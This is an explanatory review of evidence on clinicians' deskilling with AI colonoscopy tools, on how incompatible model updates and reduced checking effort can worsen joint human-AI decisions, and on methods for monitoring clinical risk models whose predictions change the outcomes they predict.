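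The timing is a bigger problem because the study compares autumn with winter, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic procedures in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients from the waiting lists may have differed from the autumn patients in ways that age and sex do not capture.

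Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the heavier workload could have left doctors with less time or made them more tired. But the additional diagnostic procedures filled slots that screening had left empty, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than it appears from these numbers. The study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument back. Shorter times would have been a sign of rushing.

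Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the study does not make clear whether all the later patients in the group without AI were placed there by chance. If staff knew the schedule, they could have booked certain patients on days with AI. Even perfect randomisation would only have made days with and without AI comparable within the same winter, without making the winter comparable with the autumn.

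Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the winter procedures with AI, less than the 28.4% they had achieved without AI in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same program raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If differences in the winter's patients had lowered unaided detection to 22.4%, a benefit of that size would have brought assisted detection to about 27%, which is within the margin of error of the observed 25.3%. The results are therefore consistent with adenomas being harder to find or less common that winter, without any deskilling, but also with deskilling for which the program partly compensated.

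Budzyń and colleagues lean towards deskilling as the explanation. They suggest it may also have lowered the unaided results in earlier randomised trials, which would have exaggerated the benefit of AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced lesions did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds because adenomas per colonoscopy still fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. The measure is noisier, so the fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). Detection of advanced adenomas did hold steady, but doctors found only about 90 in the whole study, too few to rule out a fall of one-fifth.

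### Lost ability or changed habits?

Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation is similar. They suppose that regular use of AI makes doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, which would be a loss of effort more than of ability.

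Published replies to the study propose different mechanisms. Levartovsky and Kopylov argue that endoscopists come to wait for the program's marks instead of searching systematically. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors may give less attention to spotting growths and more to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong.

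All of these would count as deskilling if the tool caused unaided performance to fall, but they need different remedies. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully may need only a reminder, while one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma needs practice. A hospital could check which problem its doctors have by showing them recorded procedures and asking them to search as carefully as they can. If they find as many adenomas as they did in a similar test before the tool arrived, their ability is probably intact.

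In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and say that better trials must establish whether the effect is real.

### The Norwegian trial

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also worked on a trial that removed the tool completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures per phase. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

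| | Before | With the tool | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors (100–1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors found significantly more while the tool was on. After the tool was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from their starting levels.

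The inexperienced doctors' final rate of 36.3% mostly reflects which of them did the work, rather than gains they kept from using the tool. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If every doctor's rate had stayed as it was before the tool, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

The inexperienced doctors' patients also changed between the first and last phases. Their median age rose from 56 to 61, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 25.8% to 15.1%. Both changes should make polyps more common, since doctors found them more often in older patients and less often in those with the disease. The published estimates for the last phase adjust for differences between doctors but not between patients, so the change in patients could hide a small loss of skill.

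Pedersen and colleagues also classify six individual doctors as deskilled, five as upskilled and two as unchanged. These labels are unreliable because, with 100 procedures in each phase, chance alone could easily move a doctor's rate by ten percentage points.

### Comparing the two studies

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Retrospective, before and after | Prospective, with before, during and after phases |
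| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, with size judged by eye |
| Exposure to AI during the later unaided procedures | AI on other days | None, after removal |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided procedures, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| Change in odds of detection (95% interval) | −31% (−47% to −11%) | Experienced: −7% (−24% to +12%). Inexperienced: +3% (−21% to +34%) |

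The results conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a true loss of between two and five points would fit both. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors includes a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%, and the Polish interval includes a fall of only about two points. The Norwegian trial is weaker evidence about inexperienced doctors. Its planners wanted 688 procedures per group in each phase to detect a five-point change, but the inexperienced group performed only 476 in the last phase.

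The outcome measures also differ in which growths they count. Much of the increase in detection with AI comes from very small adenomas, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. A doctor who had stopped noticing 3 mm growths would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. The Polish measure does not count sessile serrated lesions, a type of growth that can be hard to spot. Budzyń and colleagues agree with Levartovsky and Kopylov that deskilling might be more pronounced for these lesions.

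Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any deskilling may therefore disappear once the tool is gone. If doctors recover within a few weeks, the average for the whole last phase would show little of the loss. Comparing each doctor's first 30 procedures after removal with the later ones would test this, although 13 doctors would provide at most 390 early procedures.

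The Norwegian trial is therefore good evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill among its experienced doctors, at least for polyps of 5 mm or more. It is less informative about small or temporary losses. The Polish study is evidence that unaided detection fell soon after AI was introduced, but not that AI caused the fall.

### Evidence from Japan and from other tasks

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is more reassuring. One centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched procedures. Detection without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors who had started with high detection rates and did not change significantly among the others. But ordinary learning over three years could have offset some deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*,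 an otherwise favourable editorial, also notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI. It suggests that the AI prompts distract doctors with trivial growths. But the study was not randomised, so the rooms without AI may have had more patients with serious disease. The cancer rate there was more than double, and doctors seldom miss enough cancers to explain such a gap. If the patients did differ, the steady detection rate without AI is less reassuring.

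*Augmentation or erosion?* searched for studies across medical diagnosis in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence of lost unaided skill only in the Polish colonoscopy study. It classes this evidence as a "signal", its label for findings from single studies or from designs open to confounding.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that radiation oncology staff felt their skills in manual planning and checking had weakened after they began using an AI planning tool. Such accounts can reveal which skills to test, but without a measurement from before the tool was introduced, they cannot show how much skill anyone has lost.

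People may lose more skill after using a tool for many years. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Lenharo also reports a trial in which 52 software engineers did a coding task with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. This is a failure to learn rather than the loss of an existing skill. If a hospital's new doctors have always worked with AI, the average unaided performance of its staff could fall through turnover, even if none of the experienced doctors had got worse.

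### What removing the tool can show

A withdrawal phase, in which people work without the tool, helps to separate lost skill from other causes. Suppose a hospital's assisted accuracy has fallen from 90% to 86%, and replaying old cases shows no change in the tool. The hospital switches the tool off for a month. If unaided accuracy on similar cases is 74%, compared with 80% before the launch, lost skill is a plausible cause. If it is still 80%, the hospital should look at reliance instead. The test works only if someone measured unaided accuracy before the launch.

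Removing a useful tool may also harm patients. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI. Simulation avoids the risk to patients, but people may try harder in a test than at work.

The main weakness of a withdrawal phase is that it always comes last. The change in unaided performance then combines two effects:

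change in unaided performance = effect of having used the tool + change that would have happened anyway

In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors' last phase came an average of 17 months after their first. If ordinary practice had raised their detection by four points and using the tool had lowered it by four, the trial would have shown no change. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tested whether time affected detection. They found no significant effect, but time and phase advanced together, so a statistical model can hardly separate their effects.

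A parallel group that never uses the tool would solve much of this problem, because it shows how detection changes over time without the tool. If that group's detection rises by four points while the former users' stays level, using the tool has probably left the former users about four points lower than they would otherwise have been. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people's accuracy on new items, measured just after they used AI, declined over several weeks. The study had no group without AI, so the cause of the decline remains uncertain.

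*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) did include such a group. In one of its experiments, some participants had AI help with the first 12 of a series of fraction problems and then lost it, while others worked alone throughout. The first group solved more problems with the AI, but after losing it they solved fewer than the others and skipped more. Both groups had the same amount of time to get tired, so fatigue alone is an unlikely explanation. The skipping suggests that people gave up sooner, which is again a change in effort and not necessarily in ability.

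Comparison with a parallel group can still mislead if researchers select people unevenly. The experiment excluded participants who could not solve basic fraction problems, but some in the AI group may have passed by submitting the AI's answers. That would have left more weak participants in the AI group and exaggerated the later drop, so the researchers addressed the problem in a second experiment. A hospital could make the same mistake if it chose doctors for a withdrawal test by their assisted results. It should use their unaided results from before the launch.

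## How does a change in the tool alter the way people use it?

The tests described so far examine the tool and its users separately. Replaying old cases leaves out the users, and showing users stored advice leaves out any change in the tool. People who use a tool for long enough learn where it tends to be wrong, so they check its advice there and accept it elsewhere. These tests are therefore less helpful after an update, which can change where the tool makes errors while users keep their old habits.

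In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues introduced the idea that an update can be compatible or incompatible with what users have learned. Their workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives an example. A doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. She doesn't know about the new errors, so she may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

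### How a better tool can lead to worse decisions

Suppose that an update raises a similar tool's accuracy from 85% to 88%. Half of the patients are elderly, and the doctor is right 90% of the time in both age groups when she decides for herself. The figures in this invented example are right decisions:

| | Elderly (500) | Younger (500) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool alone | 490 | 360 | 850 |
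| New tool alone | 385 | 495 | 880 |
| Doctor alone | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Doctor with old tool | 490 | 450 | 940 |
| Doctor with new tool, old habits | 385 | 450 | 835 |
| Doctor with new tool, new habits | 450 | 495 | 945 |

With the old tool, the doctor accepts the advice on elderly patients and decides about younger ones herself, which gives a joint accuracy of 94.0%. If she keeps this habit after the update, joint accuracy falls to 83.5%, below what either she or the new tool would achieve alone. This is because she accepts the tool's new errors on elderly patients and ignores its improved advice on younger ones. If she learns to accept the advice on younger patients and decide about elderly ones herself, joint accuracy rises to 94.5%.

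The doctor's old habits were right for the old tool, with which her new habits would have given only 81.0%. The new tool is slightly better than the old one for a doctor who knows its weaknesses. The loss comes from using the new tool with the old habits, so there is no natural way to divide it between the two.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labeled each object as defective or not and was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned them nothing. The experimenters assigned defects at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn which kinds of objects Marvin failed on, such as blue squares.

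After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. When the update removed errors without adding any, so that Marvin failed only on small blue squares, players did better than those with no update. When it also introduced new errors, players did worse than those with no update, even though Marvin was more accurate. Their performance then stabilised as they learned the new pattern of errors.

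The payments help to explain the result. If a player accepts Marvin's answer on an object that it used to get right and now gets wrong, she is 20 cents worse off, because she misses the 4 cents she would have earned and pays a 16-cent penalty. She gains nothing from the errors that Marvin has stopped making, because she still has those answers computed instead of accepting Marvin's. The players also saw the result of every decision immediately, whereas a doctor who has to wait a month to find out whether a patient returns to hospital will probably take much longer to adjust.

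### Measuring compatibility

The compatibility score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

In the hospital example, suppose that the new tool repeats all ten of the old tool's errors on elderly patients, and that its five errors on younger patients are also ones the old tool made. Its other 105 errors are new, so the score is 745 ÷ 850, or 0.88. This is close to the lowest possible score, although it sounds high. The new tool makes only 120 errors in total, so it would score 0.86 even if all of them were new.

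The score also doesn't account for where people rely on the tool. If the 105 new errors had all been on younger patients, the score would still be 0.88, but the doctor's decisions would not have suffered, because she decides those patients' cases herself. Bansal and colleagues also define local compatibility, which considers only the cases in which a particular user trusts the tool. Among the elderly patients, the new version is right in only 385 of the 490 cases the old version got right, or 79%. A vendor can calculate the overall score, but calculating the local one requires knowing when users trust the tool.

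The researchers simulated updates to models that predicted reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. They trained each model on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger dataset improved the AUROC every time, but compatibility, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new one also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Commercial updates would probably score higher, because two accurate versions can't score as low as 0.40. At that score, if the old model were right in 70% of cases, the new one could be right in at most 58%.

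Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old model got right

A higher λ makes the new model keep more of the old one's right answers. In the simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of predictive performance, but high compatibility could require a significant loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to improve this trade-off by fitting the update to each user, though the gains varied widely between users. Even if the new model is perfectly compatible, the doctor will keep ignoring its advice on younger patients if she never learns about its improvements.

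### How people react to errors and unfamiliar cases

Whether people keep their old habits depends on what they notice. Lu and Yin (2021) found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that people who get little feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. The doctor in the example may have stopped forming her own opinion on elderly patients, which would leave her with no disagreements to alert her to the new errors.

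A change in the inputs can have the same effect as an update, because it also changes where the tool makes errors. According to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) found that people relied on a model more for cases unlike its training data, although it was less accurate on them. One possible reason is that people also find unfamiliar cases harder and so want more help. If so, a change in the mix of cases could increase over-reliance just when the tool becomes less reliable.

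Visible errors make people more cautious. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

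| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is the observed success rate multiplied by the reward. By that standard, bids should have fallen by 20 cents between the first and last rows, but they fell by only six. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. Still, the reaction was milder than "algorithm aversion", the tendency in earlier research for people to abandon a simple algorithm after seeing even minor mistakes.

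Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising. The average bid was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, easy failures did lower bids more than hard ones among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, but only when they had seen five failures. For most participants, the number of failures seems to have mattered more than whether the tasks were easy or hard. If users of a decision aid react the same way, an update that replaces obvious errors with fewer but unexpected ones may increase their overall trust in the tool, including where it has got worse.

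People may also react at the wrong time. In the trivia tournaments described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams of experienced players could "mute" an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own. The AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they muted it. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than the ideal moment. When teams muted too early, they were almost ten questions early on average. The ideal moment is a harsh standard because identifying it requires knowing the future. However, the players quickly learned whether an answer was right, which most professionals don't.

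### When a better tool reduces effort

An update can also change how people use a tool even if the tool still errs on the same kinds of cases. If the tool is usually right, checking it may no longer seem worth the trouble. In the simple model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a person can either accept the tool's answer or make an effort that guarantees the right one. She makes the effort only if the tool is likely enough to be wrong to justify it.

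Suppose a user dislikes checking an answer as much as she dislikes a 10% chance of error. If each of the tool's answers has an 80% chance of being right, she checks every one and is always right. If that chance rises to 92%, she stops checking and is right 92% of the time. Her choice is sensible given how much she dislikes checking, but her employer gets worse decisions from a better tool. A perfect tool would make her always right again, so in this model joint performance first falls and then rises as the tool improves.

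To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. He randomly assigned each recruiter a tool that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect, or no tool at all, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The main analysis covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculated the accuracy percentages from the published regressions.

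| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Advice followed | – | 53% | 74% |

Recruiters with the better tool spent much less time on each application than those with the weaker one, a highly significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in correct decisions (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker tool scored higher only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and that result was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The number of times recruiters clicked to see more information, another measure of effort, also did not differ significantly.

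Combining the accuracy and following rates gives an estimate of how often recruiters accepted wrong advice. With the 85%-accurate tool, they accepted a wrong recommendation in about 7% of all cases, or roughly 48% of its errors. With the 75%-accurate tool, they did so in about 1% of cases, or roughly 5% of its errors. This fits the idea that the better tool made them less watchful, although 5% is suspiciously low for people who were wrong more than a quarter of the time without help.

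But the same calculation shows that recruiters with the 85% tool rejected right advice in about 18% of all cases, which reduced their accuracy far more than accepting wrong advice did. They would have done better by following the tool every time. Collins makes a similar point, arguing that people who reach only 74% accuracy with an 85% tool rely on it too little. He also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They said the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". The wording may therefore have affected effort, and he doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy.

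The experiment compared separate groups rather than following the same people through an update. It is good evidence that people spend less time checking a tool they believe to be better, but weak evidence that their decisions get worse as a result. Even so, a hospital that pays for a tool that is ten points more accurate might see no improvement in joint performance, and this would be hard to explain from the tool's test results alone.

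### Three rules for assigning the cause

When an update and people's habits combine to cause a decline, an investigator needs a rule for naming the cause. The rule could plausibly be to choose the first trigger, the largest contributor or whatever is easiest to fix. In the hospital example, suppose the vendor has withdrawn the old version and would need three months to train a more compatible one. A course for the hospital's 200 doctors would take 400 working hours. With a day's work, the hospital's IT department could display the tool's accuracy for each age group beside its advice, but nobody thought of this when the update arrived.

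| Rule | Cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First trigger | The vendor's update | Joint accuracy was 94.0% until it arrived |
| Largest contributor | The doctors' use of the tool | The accuracy formula attributes a 12.0-point loss to use and a 1.5-point gain to the tool |
| Cheapest repair | The hospital's introduction of the update | A day's work could restore accuracy if doctors act on the new information |

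The first trigger of the decline is usually easy to find if the hospital has kept a record of versions. But which change counts as first depends on how far back one looks. The vendor may have updated the tool because a laboratory changed its tests, and the laboratory may also have had a good reason. Attributing the decline to its first trigger can also discourage useful updates, since the new version would have improved decisions if the doctors had known about its weaknesses.

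The largest contributor depends on how the analyst groups the cases. The figures in the table come from treating all 1,000 patients as one group, averaging over the two orders of calculation, and assuming that the doctor's own judgement on younger patients is equally good whether the tool is right or wrong. The share of the tool's errors that she corrects falls from 84% to 4%, which looks like a collapse in vigilance even though she follows the same rule as before.

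Calculating each age group separately reverses the result. The doctor accepts all advice on elderly patients in both periods, so the tool's lower accuracy on those patients explains the entire 10.5-point decline. Her accuracy on younger patients doesn't change. This calculation describes what happened more faithfully, but an analyst would have to know that age matters before choosing it.

Someone who has to restore performance quickly most needs to know which repair is easiest, but that is weak evidence of who or what was at fault. The easiest repair also depends on the options available, and would be to the tool if the vendor could restore the old version overnight. An easy repair may also fail, since doctors who are used to trusting the tool on elderly patients may ignore the accuracy figures.

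For the recruiters with the 85% tool, the easiest fix might be to take them out of the decision, as Collins suggests for simple prediction tasks like this one. In the hospital, taking the doctor out would give 88.0%, which is better than the 83.5% she gets with her old habits but well below the 94.5% she could reach by learning where the new version fails.

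## Why can outcome records mislead about which of the two has changed?

The calculations so far need a right answer that doesn't depend on what anyone does with the advice. Software that looks for growths in the bowel has one, because the doctor's decision doesn't change whether a growth is there. When a tool predicts a future event, however, acting on the prediction may change whether the event happens. If the tool warns of sepsis and doctors give antibiotics in time, the sepsis may never occur. The record then contains a warning but no sepsis, as it would after a false alarm.

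A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, which is called performativity. If a prediction leads a doctor to give a patient antibiotics, independent experts cannot correct for this effect by reviewing the case afterwards, because they cannot observe what would have happened without the antibiotics.

### How treatment changes the measured accuracy

Suppose that a tool flags patients who have a 40% risk of a complication if nobody treats them, and that treatment halves the risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) in the hospital's records is then:

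observed PPV = u × (1 − t × e)

Here u is the flagged patients' risk of complications without treatment, t is the share of them clinicians treat, and e is the proportion of complications that treatment prevents (0.5 in this example). For simplicity, we assume clinicians choose whom to treat at random.

| | Untreated risk | Share treated | Observed PPV | Complications per 1,000 flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
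| Few patients treated | 40% | 20% | 36% | 360 |
| Most patients treated | 40% | 80% | 24% | 240 |
| Worse tool, no treatment | 30% | 0% | 30% | 300 |

When clinicians go from treating 20% of flagged patients to treating 80%, they prevent 120 more complications per 1,000 flagged patients. The observed PPV therefore falls by 12 points, although the tool is the same, and anyone looking for drift would probably find this alarming.

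In the last row, both the tool and its use have got worse. A data fault has made the tool flag healthier patients, and clinicians have stopped acting on its warnings. Yet the observed PPV rises from 24% to 30%, so the tool seems to have improved.

Some predictions have the opposite effect and make themselves come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a high chance of death, which leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Suppose that 60 of 100 such patients would die with full treatment. If doctors withdraw it from a random half of them and all of those die, total deaths rise to 80, so greater reliance on the model raises its observed PPV from 60% to 80% and makes it look more accurate.

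A related problem, selective labels, arises when the decision determines whether the outcome is observed. For example, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

### Monitoring only untreated patients

If the records show who received treatment, a hospital can look at untreated patients separately. In the second row of the table, 200 of every 1,000 flagged patients went untreated, and 80 of those 200 (40%) had the complication. That is the same rate as before, so the tool has not changed.

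*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for tools that predict what will happen under standard care. One example is TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner. Clinicians' earlier experience with TREWS alerts affected how they responded to later ones, so the share of patients they treat will probably keep changing.

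Untreated patients are not typical, however. If clinicians trust the tool, most of the patients they leave untreated will have low predicted risks, so an overall measure such as the error rate among untreated patients can change whenever treatment habits do. Feng and colleagues instead check calibration by comparing predicted and actual risks among patients with similar predictions. If the tool gives a group of untreated patients a 40% risk, about 40% of them should have the complication, regardless of how many similar patients were treated.

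This comparison is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, whether they are treated is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability, or no unmeasured confounding. The condition fails if a doctor treats the patients who look frail and the tool has no information about frailty. If the record contains such a factor, analysts can add it to the comparison.

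The second condition allows doctors to use information that the record lacks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose that half of the flagged patients are frail, with a 50% risk, and the others have a 30% risk. Doctors always treat the frail patients and use only the tool's score to decide about the rest. The untreated patients then have a 30% risk, not the 40% average for all flagged patients, whether doctors treat few or most of the others. If the tool deteriorates and the risk in both groups drops by ten points, the risk among untreated patients also drops by ten points. The record therefore shows the correct change in risk, even though it understates the average by ten points both before and after.

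The second condition fails if doctors change how they choose which patients to treat. If they used to ignore frailty and now treat all the frail patients first, the risk among untreated patients falls from 40% to 30%, even though the tool hasn't changed. The method still works if doctors only treat more patients, but not for every change in whom they treat. This is a serious limitation for diagnosing a decline, because a change in how people use the tool is one of the possible explanations.

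Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor. When this change coincided with the tool's decline, it partly hid the decline and reduced the chance of detecting it by 30%. They consider this worst case unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the tool got worse.

### A chart with moving limits

Feng and colleagues track the untreated patients with a version of the cumulative sum chart, which the British X-ray study used to follow its readers. In its simplest form, the chart adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions. If the predicted risk is 40% but the true risk has fallen to 30%, the total will drop by about 20 over 200 patients, while chance alone would rarely move it by more than 14.

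Nobody knows in advance when a decline will begin, so the chart calculates a sum for every possible starting point and uses the largest. Its alarm limit also changes over time. A computer simulates many sets of outcomes for the same patients, assuming the tool's accuracy hasn't changed. It then sets the limit so that only a chosen share of these sets, such as 10%, would trigger an alarm during the whole monitoring period. Recalculating the limit accounts for changes in which patients go untreated and for uncertainty about the tool's initial accuracy. False alarms were more frequent than intended when the initial period included too few patients.

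The more doctors trust the tool, the fewer flagged patients they leave untreated. In the worked example, a hospital needs about 180 untreated flagged patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 40% to 30%. The tool must flag about 225 patients to reach that number if doctors treat 20% of them, and about 900 if doctors treat 80%.

In the simulations, over-trust meant that doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This substantially delayed detection of the tool's decline when the decline mostly affected the highest-risk patients. It made little difference when the decline affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally, because it still showed in the outcomes of untreated low-risk patients. Over-trust can therefore hide a fault in the tool, but only if the fault mainly affects the patients whom doctors treat.

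A common alternative is to give more weight to untreated patients of the kinds doctors usually treat. If doctors leave one in five patients of some kind untreated, each untreated patient counts as five. If they leave one in fifty untreated, each counts as fifty, and a single outcome can greatly alter the result. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the work, compares the two approaches. When doctors' trust was high, the weighted chart had no power to detect the decline, even though the researchers had supplied the true treatment probabilities, which a hospital would not know.

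Regular retraining also delayed alarms. After a large simulated shift, the median alarm came 80 observations later with a continually updated model than with a fixed one. After a small shift, the updated model often recovered before the chart could detect anything, and fewer than half the runs produced an alarm.

### Predicting nausea during the pandemic

Feng and colleagues also applied the chart to real records of 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, and could have helped anaesthetists decide who needed preventive drugs. The researchers trained it on data from January 2018 to May 2019, kept it unchanged after that, and simulated monitoring from mid-December 2019. They counted patients who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. The chart's values started to climb in May 2020, and it raised an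 alarm late that year.

The researchers offer three explanations: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and infection had affected many people's health. The method is supposed to separate the first, a change in practice, from a change in the model's accuracy. But the "untreated" group included patients who had received one drug as well as those who had received none, so if the department started giving one drug to more of them, the model's predictions would look too high. The alarm is good evidence that the relation between predictions and outcomes changed, but it doesn't identify the cause.

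A second test retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. The chart showed no loss of calibration, but this is weak evidence that retraining solved the problem. Because the data was split, the chart's initial period ran from July 2019 to October 2020, which included the months when the first chart had begun to climb. The baseline may therefore already have contained the change.

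The retrained model was also poor at ranking patients. Its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59 according to the published paper, or from 0.59 to 0.63 according to the 2022 version. Random guessing would score 0.50. A model can be well calibrated and still do little to distinguish patients who will be sick from those who won't.

### Choosing what to monitor

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) ask which measure of performance a hospital should monitor. Their example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of returning to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment after five days.

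They distinguish the observed PPV from the causal PPV. The causal PPV without follow-up is the share of flagged patients who would return if none of them had an appointment. In the earlier worked example, this causal PPV was 40% in both of the first two rows, while the observed PPV fell from 36% to 24%. The causal PPV describes the tool alone, while the observed PPV also reflects how the tool is used.

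Treatment is only one source of bias in this example. Hospitals may also be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the model has labelled high-risk, which would raise the observed PPV. Doctors may consult the model only for difficult cases, or use it too early in a patient's stay. Each of these habits may change over time.

The researchers compare three criteria for raising an alarm. The first two also use the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who do not have the event.

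| | When to raise an alarm | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance | PPV or NPV falls below a threshold | Easy to interpret | Can miss a decline in one group |
| Subgroup performance | PPV or NPV falls below a threshold in a chosen subgroup | Can reveal a decline in that group | Needs more data to set the thresholds |
| Overconfidence | Predicted risks are too extreme in some subgroup | Needs no weighting by treatment probability | Harder to interpret |

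A prediction of 80% is overconfident if the true risk is 70%, and so is a prediction of 20% if the true risk is 30%. This criterion is stricter than the other two, so an alarm may mean only that the model was badly calibrated for a small group from the start.

Each criterion can use ordinary records, in which clinicians choose who gets an appointment, or data from patients whom the hospital assigns to follow-up at random. With ordinary records, all three criteria require that clinicians have no unrecorded reasons for their choices. The first two also require that every kind of patient has some chance of either getting an appointment or not, and they need a preliminary period in which analysts learn how clinicians choose. The overconfidence criterion needs neither and allows treatment habits to change during monitoring, which is a considerable advantage when a change in use is a suspected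 cause of a decline.

### Which methods detected a decline fastest?

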